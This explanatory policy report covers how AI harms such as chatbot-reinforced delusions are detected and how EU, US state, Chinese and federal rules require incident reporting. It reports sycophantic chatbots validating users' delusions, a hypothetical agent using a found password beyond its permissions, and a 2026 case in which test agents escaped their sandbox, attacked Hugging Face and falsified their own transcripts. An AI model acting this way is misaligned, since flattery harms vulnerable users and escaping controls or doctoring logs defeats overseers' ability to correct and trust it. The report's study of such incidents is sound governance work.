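- August 2023: Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, warned in a journal editorial that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions. Østergaard had a "gut feeling" about this after trying out ChatGPT, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.
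- March 2025: OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that these users felt better understood by ChatGPT than by any human, and believed it was revealing deep truths about the universe to them.
- May 2025: *Rolling Stone* described a discussion on Reddit titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis". A teacher had started it because her partner believed ChatGPT gave him "the answers to the universe", and others replied with similar stories about people close to them. The website Mind Matters quotes the article.
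- June 2025: AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* gathered news reports about several users. Police had reportedly killed one of them, and others had ended up in involuntary psychiatric care.
- August 2025: OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledged that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The same week, the OECD's monitor listed a Canadian man's delusions as an incident of psychological harm, in OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025).
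- October 2025: OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models.
- December 2025: American attorneys general warned big technology companies about "delusional" outputs, according to a news report that *DelusionEval* (2026) cites.

Clinicians also published their first descriptions of individual patients around this time. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) summarises a 2025 report by Pierre and colleagues about a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could digitally resurrect her dead sibling through a chatbot. She had gone 36 hours without sleep and had recently started taking stimulants again.

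One person predicted this harm 19 months before the emails reached OpenAI. But OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress, according to the reprint of Hill and Valentino-DeVries's article in Khaleej Times.

OpenAI's product tests had a similar gap. In late April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that no test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the other tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

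User ratings are a poor way to find harm from flattery, because people enjoy being flattered. The people who emailed OpenAI in March were also delighted, and many of the complaints came later from partners and relatives.

The problem was still easy to overlook once it reached a public database. The AI Incident Database counted several people's experiences over four months as one incident. Using MIT's scheme of 24 categories, a language model then filed the incident under "overreliance and unsafe use", which is broad enough to cover many unrelated problems. A *New York Times* investigation assembled a larger set of cases, identifying nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, with nine people hospitalised and three dead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

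### What drug safety learned from thalidomide

Drug regulators faced the same problem in the 1960s. A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in around 10,000 babies. In December 1961, four years after sales began, *The Lancet* printed a short letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who had seen such malformations in babies whose mothers had taken the drug. He asked whether other readers had seen the same thing.

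Several countries responded by giving doctors a permanent place to send such observations. Britain introduced its Yellow Card in 1964, and the World Health Organization began pooling reports from ten countries in 1968. A doctor could report any suspected side effect without proving that the drug had caused it. A single doctor can rarely prove this, but a regulator who receives the same suspicion from twenty doctors has reason to investigate.

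The evidence on chatbots and delusions is at this stage of suspicion. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements, but call this mechanism provisional. Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can contribute to delusions, but wants researchers to test the idea. A reporting system that required proof would have excluded nearly all of these cases.

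The harm from thalidomide was also easier to detect than many others, because the malformations were so rare that a few cases stood out. If the drug had slightly raised the risk of heart attacks instead, doctors might have seen nothing unusual. Similarly, a user's relative may well connect the chatbot with a delusion about a conscious AI, but is less likely to connect it with a gradual withdrawal from friends.

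### Signal detection: which reports stand out?

Signal detection is a statistical search for combinations of product and harm that appear in reports more often than expected. It is useful to a regulator with thousands of reports, which cannot rely on someone remembering a similar one. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of one product's reports that mention a harm with the same share in reports about all other products.

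Suppose a regulator holds 10,000 reports about chatbots, of which 400 concern a chatbot called X:

| | Mention delusions | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | c = 30 | d = 9,570 | 9,600 |

**Ratio = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (12/400) / (30/9,600) = 3% / 0.3125% = 9.6**

If delusions were as common in reports about X as in the others, the regulator would expect only one or two such reports among the 400, rather than 12. A widely used rule in drug safety flags a combination when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. This case easily meets all three conditions. A computer can repeat the calculation for every product and every harm in the records, so nobody has to suspect delusions in advance. But the reports must describe what happened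 in enough detail for a person or software to pick out the word "delusion", and a form that offered only "other" would hide all 42 cases.

Next, a person has to read the 12 reports. Some may be duplicates, some users may have had delusions before they used the chatbot, and other cases may have another possible cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient who used a chatbot at length to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot described the patient's symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening. The drug could have started the episode and the chatbot made it worse, but a ratio cannot separate the two effects.

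The ratio of 9.6 does not mean that X is 9.6 times as dangerous, because the formula does not account for how many people use X. The same 400 reports would give the same ratio whether X had one million users or 100 million. The ratio can also change when the harm does not. If 200 of the reports about X concerned a billing error, and the company had instead fixed the error before anyone complained, X would have 12 delusion reports out of 200, and the ratio would double to 19.2.

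Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose a newspaper writes about X and 24 more families report old cases. X then has 36 delusion reports out of 424, and the ratio rises to about 27. If the coverage is about chatbots in general, delusion reports about X's rivals may rise instead, which would lower the ratio and hide the signal.

A flaw that all chatbots share is harder still to find this way. If 3% of the reports about the other chatbots also mentioned delusions (288 out of 9,600), the ratio would be 1, and X would look normal. This is a serious weakness for AI, because companies train their chatbots in similar ways and more than one chatbot is sycophantic. A regulator could partly address it by comparing this year's reports with last year's, or reports about chatbots with reports about other software.

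The method also needs many reports in one place. Public AI incident databases have few entries about any one product, and repeated news coverage of a single case can look like a cluster. The companies probably hold far more complaints, but a company that sees only its own can't compare them with rivals' figures.

### Following a new harm through phases

After someone has identified a new harm, a regulator needs to know whether it is spreading. Abraham and colleagues propose to classify AI incidents by phase, much as health agencies did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when case counts were unreliable but governments still had to act. They define six phases:

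| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, perhaps because nobody has looked |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but are less frequent and less severe |
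| Rare, mitigated | Cases are few and mild because controls work |

A regulator might simply watch a harm in one of the first two phases, and send investigators when it reaches the third or fourth.

To identify a harm's phase, the researchers first adjust the incident count for late reports, exposure and, where necessary, media attention. They then calculate how far each month is above or below the long-run average and whether the three-month trend is upward. They classify the harm as rapidly expanding if the upward trend is clear, and as endemic and unmitigated if the level is high without such a trend. Because the calculation compares a harm with its own history, one that has always been severe could look average.

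The researchers tested the method on driverless cars by applying the same rules to the AI Incident Database and to California's mandatory collision reports. The two sources gave the same phase in only 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although California recorded at least one collision in every month.

Abraham and colleagues concluded that the calculation is not enough by itself and that experts should make the final decision. To illustrate this, they read the database's entries with some knowledge of the industry and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal after the dragging accident in 2023. This is less convincing than a blind test because the researchers also had the official collision data. As they acknowledge, the events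 mark changes in how many cars were on the road rather than in how dangerous each car was.

They also tried the method on deepfake incidents, where the adjusted figures rose in March 2022, before the raw count surged in 2023. Under the six-phase rules, the later period counted as "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers labelled it "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the problem at a structural level. Their decision seems reasonable, but the two labels would suggest very different policies, and the data did not show which was right.

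The phase model would not have revealed chatbot delusions, because someone has to define a type of incident before anyone can assign it a phase. A new harm also has even fewer recorded cases than driverless cars do. The model could be more useful a year or two later, for deciding whether a known harm still needs attention.

### What individual reports cannot reveal

Some harms never produce a report, however good the form is. Suppose an employer's hiring software lowers the chance of an interview for applicants over 50 from 10% to 8%. Among 10,000 such applicants, 200 lose an interview they would otherwise have had. They receive the same rejection as the 9,000 who would have been rejected anyway, so no applicant can tell that the software made the difference, and many do not know that the employer used any. Only someone who compares the results for older and younger applicants can find the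 pattern.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives the similar example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. The lender might eventually replace the model without anyone identifying the problem. Slow harms like this, spread across many people, are among the least likely to enter an incident database.

Private harms are also hard to report. A user who depends on a chatbot may be ashamed, or may not see it as a problem. A person with a delusion usually believes it, so they have no reason to complain about a chatbot that agrees with them.

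### Surveys and platform data

Surveys can reach people who would never file a report. *A pragmatic classification framework* cites one from October 2025 in which 35% of American adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. In another, from spring 2025, 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, chatbots designed for personal conversation. These figures measure exposure and show that a new harm in this area could affect many people.

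Surveys are less suited to rare harms. If a problem affects 0.07% of users, a survey of 2,000 users would include one or two affected people. People also cannot tell an interviewer about a harm they have not noticed.

The companies can look at a much larger group. OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025, so 0.07% would be about 600,000 people. Psychosis and mania also occur in people who have never used a chatbot, so the estimate does not show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed.

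Something so rare is also hard to measure. If 500 of every million users really showed such signs, a detector that found 400 of them and wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else would add about 300 false alarms. The company would then report 700 cases per million, or 0.07%, and more than 40% of them would be mistakes. OpenAI warns of this problem.

Platform data can still show a company how its product behaves once it knows what to look for. OpenAI wrote a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 27% of them, compared with 92% for the October update. As with OpenAI's self-harm tests, these results don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. But the low-scoring August version had been on the market for about two months, and OpenAI had only just added such conversations to its standard tests.

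### Searching records and conversations

Researchers can also look for harm in records kept for other purposes. A Danish team searched the psychiatric notes of nearly 54,000 patients, written from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found mentions in the records of 126 patients. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* reports that 38 patients had notes suggesting that a chatbot might have harmed their mental health, most commonly by making delusions worse. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms.

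The team found these cases without anyone having to file an incident report. But staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the study cannot show how common the harm is. Publicity can distort medical records too. The number of relevant notes rose over time, but Østergaard, who led the study, thinks part of the increase came from greater awareness among staff, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

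Conversation logs show harms in more detail. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people whose chatbot use had gone wrong. Nine of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of whether the AI was conscious. GPT-4o was the chatbot in 81% of the conversations. Sycophancy and delusions also appeared in conversations with GPT-5, but there were too few of those conversations to compare the two models.

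Unlike a short incident report, these logs can show how a delusion develops. But they don't measure how often this happens, because the study did not include a group of typical users. The OECD's monitor also lists the study, under the title *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026). If the press had already covered any of the 19 people, the monitor may now include them twice.

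A company can examine a much broader set of conversations. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy when people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. According to results quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Many of the delusions in the Reddit stories were spiritual, so a similar search of ChatGPT's logs in early 2025 might have led OpenAI to the right conversations before the newspapers did.

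Even this search began with a behaviour that researchers had already named. To find something new, a company would also need people to read a sample of conversations without a checklist, especially those that are unusually long or in which a user's beliefs change sharply. This would be slow and raise privacy concerns, but it would give more weight to the kind of vague unease that OpenAI's testers expressed in April 2025, which turned out to be a better warning than the company's measurements.

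## What do AI incident reporting laws require now?

As of December 2026, the European Union, China and California require AI companies to report certain incidents to the authorities. Similar rules in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. US federal law has no general reporting requirement, although federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026.

The three state laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

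| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: largest general-purpose models | California | New York | Illinois | China: generative AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Provider of the system | Provider of the model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Provider of a public service |
| **Trigger** | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Illegal content or illegal use |
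| **Deadline** | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No fixed number of days |
| **Recipient** | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Relevant authorities |
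| **Maximum penalty** | Each member state sets its own | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | Penalties under other laws, or suspension of the service |
| **Does the public see reports?** | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | No; yearly summary for lawmakers from 2027 | No; yearly summary for lawmakers from 2028 | No; yearly summary for lawmakers by 2029 | No duty to publish |
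| **Start** | August 2, 2026 on paper, probably later in practice | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 15, 2023 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, called providers, must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. High-risk systems include AI safety components in some regulated products, such as lifts, and AI that helps make sensitive decisions, for instance about job applicants or loans.

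A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other incident. These are maximums, and a provider that has already established a probable link between its system and the harm must report immediately. It can send an incomplete report first. The provider must also investigate, and until it has informed the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause.

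The word "indirectly" matters because a person often makes the final decision. Suppose software that ranks emergency calls gives a heart attack a low priority, so the dispatcher sends an ambulance too late and the patient dies. The death would be a serious incident even though the software didn't cause it by itself. In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on how to interpret such terms.

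The clause on fundamental rights covers harms that the American state laws leave out. Hiring software that illegally disadvantages older applicants could cause a serious incident under EU law even if no one is physically hurt. However, a provider that sells it to hundreds of employers may never see whom they interviewed.

Article 73 does not require reports of near misses. It also leaves most incidents with medical devices to the device rules, and requires a separate report only if the incident involves fundamental rights.

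### Did the Digital Omnibus delay Article 73?

The Digital Omnibus, a package that amends the EU's AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Its best-known change delays the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to AI for sensitive decisions from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

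The delay applies to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, according to both Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the final text from the Council of the EU (2026). The delay provisions do not mention Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. The Council's text gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's general starting date, so Article 73 has formally applied since then.

In practice, the reporting duty may apply to almost nothing yet. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, Section 1, which the Omnibus postponed, so a provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must tell its provider about serious incidents, but that duty is in Section 3 and also starts late. Until that duty applies, a provider may not hear about an incident at a customer's office.

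The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery out of the main part of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add matching requirements, including those of Article 73, to the machinery regulation by August 2028. The Council's text gives alignment with the high-risk rules as a reason for this date. This suggests that lawmakers expected incident reporting to begin at the same time as the other high-risk rules.

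If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before a cut-off date, it can keep selling the same model without additional obligations unless it significantly changes the design. An old hiring program with an unchanged design would therefore seem to fall outside Article 73 even after 2027. The exemption probably matters less for software with frequent major updates.

### The largest general-purpose models in the EU

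Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the EU threshold or add one below it. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

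Article 55 requires the provider to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The deadlines come from the EU's Code of Practice, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises:

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
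| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused a death or a disruption of infrastructure is enough to require a report. The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It can group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest incident. It has to keep its records for at least five years.

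The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter and can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta has not signed, so it has to show compliance in another way. Article 55 also binds Meta, but it requires reports "without undue delay" and sets no fixed deadline. If Meta reported an incident after three weeks, for example, it would have to persuade the AI Office that the delay was not undue.

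The Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal points out that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. It is also a weaker promise than the FAA's promise to pilots, because it does not waive any penalty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI nevertheless told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

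### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a critical safety incident. As set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it covers four kinds of event:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.
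- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- Loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

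This is a much higher threshold than the EU's. Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, who then dies. A company that has signed the EU's Code would have ten days to report the death if it reasonably suspected that its model was a cause. Under the state laws, a single death has to be reported only if it resulted from tampering with the weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois do not define "loss of control", but a chatbot that gives terrible advice in an ordinary conversation probably does not qualify.

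How much harm is required is also unclear in some cases. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon that could have killed hundreds of people but killed three, lawyers could argue that a catastrophic risk had become reality, because the danger was catastrophic and people died from it, or that it had not, because the catastrophe never happened.

The clause on deception is the only one that applies even if no one is harmed, so it comes closest to requiring reports of near misses. But it excludes many incidents, such as an agent ignoring a restriction without deceiving its developer. The developer also has to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and may be the only party with the logs.

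### California

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under its reporting section, reproduced by CounselStack, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

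In California, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it but doesn't have to, so a report that was correct when filed could remain incomplete. The EU's Code requires regular updates and a final report with the root cause.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

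The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report. For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. The EU's maximum is 3%, which would be $600 million for a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours. According to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start either when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The "or" leaves some doubt about whether a developer can wait for its own formal conclusion. Illinois's law avoids this doubt because it mentions only reasonable belief. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger as California.

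New York is already preparing for the law to take effect. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, part of the Department of Financial Services, opened an online portal on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large frontier developers must register there by January 1. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

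In New York, the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large frontier developers can be penalized. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) states that the act does not give private citizens a right to sue over violations.

New York's reporting rules could become broader without a new law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, including for information about what happened after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to ask for the follow-up reports that the act leaves optional.

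Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to report each incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The penalties match New York's. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their published safety framework and the act's transparency rules.

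The audit examines how the company carries out its framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor might therefore find that a company had no working method for spotting incidents, a problem that would never appear in an incident report. The audit does not directly cover the reporting section.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three state laws and supports this general approach. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The case for flexibility is reasonable, but the definition of a critical safety incident is itself a detailed rule, and lawmakers will have to change it if a new kind of serious incident does not fit.

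### One theft under four laws

Deadlines of similar length can start at very different times. Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a developer that has signed the EU's Code discovers that hackers have stolen the weights of its best model. Nobody has been injured. The developer has until March 6 to tell the AI Office, because a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to start the Code's deadline. It does not have to tell California, New York or Illinois about the theft.

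On March 15 the developer learns that the hackers used the model to disable hospital equipment, injuring a patient. The theft is now a critical safety incident, so the developer must report it to New York and Illinois by March 18 and to California by March 30. If the hackers still threatened other patients, the developer would also have to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

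In this example, the AI Office could have known about the theft before the attack on the hospital, but the states would have found out only afterwards, however quickly the developer reported. A short reporting deadline does little to prevent harm if it starts only when the harm occurs.

### Who gets to read the reports

In all three states, incident reports are exempt from public records laws, so a journalist cannot get one through a records request. Officials can share reports with other parts of the government. When they do, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security, while officials in New York can decide whether to consider those risks.

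Lawmakers in each state will get a yearly summary of anonymised and combined information, starting in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. The summaries may not contain much. Only a few companies train models of this size, so if one had a single serious incident in a year, almost any detail could identify that company.

NHTSA, by contrast, publishes individual crash reports, which let researchers find the duplicates and missing details in them. Nobody outside government will be able to check the AI reports this way.

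Each state law also allows a developer to meet a federal incident reporting standard instead of the state's, if the state has designated the federal standard as at least equivalent. The federal standard can come from a guidance document as well as a law. Once a developer chooses this option, failing to follow the federal standard violates state law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding for some companies. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also required independent audits.

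### Does China have AI incident reporting?

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to AI services open to the public. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, take steps such as retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. If someone uses the service for illegal activities, the provider must restrict or suspend that user, keep a record, and report the activity.

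Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. Operators of critical information infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. The rules cover software and hardware failures as well as attacks, so an AI company could have to report a major breakdown. They apply to network operators whether or not they use AI.

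Wei and Heim count China's 2023 regulation as a mandate to report incidents with general-purpose AI, while other comparisons of AI safety laws cover only the EU and the American states. The difference depends on what counts as an incident. The regulation requires AI companies to tell the government when their systems produce illegal content, and Chinese law bans a good deal of political speech. A company might therefore have to report a chatbot's harmless joke about a leader, but might not have to report medical advice that was dangerous but legal.

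It makes sense to include China when asking whether governments hear about bad outputs from AI. Its regulation is much less useful for learning about injuries, and neither set of rules produces a public record that researchers could compare with records from other countries.

### What US federal law requires

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behavior by their models. Other laws can apply, depending on the consequences (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. State data breach laws apply if personal data has leaked, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its AI.

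These laws can put the duty to report on the victim instead of the developer. If an AI agent broke into a publicly traded company's network, that company might have to tell its investors. The agent's developer, if privately owned, would have no such duty, even though it would probably know much more about why the agent did it. A company that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

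In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications to a real government website during a test, the White House took a firmer line. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents that involve their models and move quickly to remedy any harm, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

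Congress had passed no incident reporting law that the task force could use to enforce this "must." Companies that depend on government contracts or goodwill may well comply anyway, but it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

The day after Michael received this assignment, three federal agencies published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents while training and evaluating advanced AI agents. They were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidance is voluntary. It describes channels for sharing information with the three agencies, and it defines two kinds of event:

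- In a **control incident**, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
- A **control near miss** does not become a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

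Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a program run faster, but the agent lacks permission to change the server. It finds an employee's password in a file and uses it to make the change. This would be a control incident if the action was significant. If the server required a second form of identification and the agent got no further, the attempt would probably be a near miss.

How an event is classified also depends on its cause. If the agent had used the password because a hacker hid an instruction to do so on a web page it read, the event would be closer to an ordinary cyberattack, in which someone outside the company tries to make the system misbehave. The guidance would not treat it primarily as a control incident. Investigators may not know the cause until they have read the agent's logs, so a company that waits for certainty before reporting could lose a lot of time.

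The state laws would require a report about the stolen password only if the agent had deceived its developer and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, or if a loss of control had hurt or killed someone. The federal definition covers far more of what can go wrong with AI agents, but no company has to use it.

Merken and Scarcella describe a bill in Congress that would require AI companies to tell the government when a model behaves dangerously, for instance by trying to escape human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". A Senate proposal would instead let the secretary of commerce ask AI companies for evidence that they are taking precautions against harm. Neither had become law by mid-September 2026.

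International commitments are even weaker. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The declaration sets no deadline for alerts, so a signatory could take months to send one without breaking its promise.

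## How did the rules apply to the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California's reporting law and the EU's reporting duty for the largest models were both in force by then. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in, but California officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold.

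### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI's researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped this environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently without being instructed to.

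Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

The investigator was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas early accounts said they wanted the answers.

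METR's investigation focused on the agents. A regulator would also want to know about the company, and in July Arnold and Llerena listed some of the questions: how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it warned the people affected. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes the investigations of this and other agent incidents as voluntary and limited, and says they left important questions unanswered.

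An investigator also could not trust every record of what the agents did, because some agents had falsified their own transcripts.

### Why California did not require a report

Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, which left only the clause on deception. Arnold and Llerena compared the break-in with each part of that clause:

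| Condition | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring | Unclear in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing |
| This happens "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | Arguably yes, because OpenAI was testing skill at cyberattacks in a closed environment and did not plan an attack on a real company |
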